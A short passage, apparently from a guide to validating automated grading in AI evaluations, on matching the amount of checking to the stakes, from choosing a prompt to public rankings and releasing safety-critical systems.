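How much of this checking is worth doing depends on the consequences of a wrong score. A team choosing between two prompts for a travel-writing assistant might label 100 answers, swap their order and accept a rough result, because it can easily reverse the decision. A public ranking needs all seven steps for every model on it, since small differences in leniency can change the order. If the grades will decide whether a medical or safety-critical system is released, experts should supply the labels, and the team should set a limit on missed failures before it sees the results and use evidence from outside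 the grader. The UK AI Security Institute largely automates the grading of its question-and-answer tests, but for a full assessment of a system's capabilities it always combines them with other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised trials.
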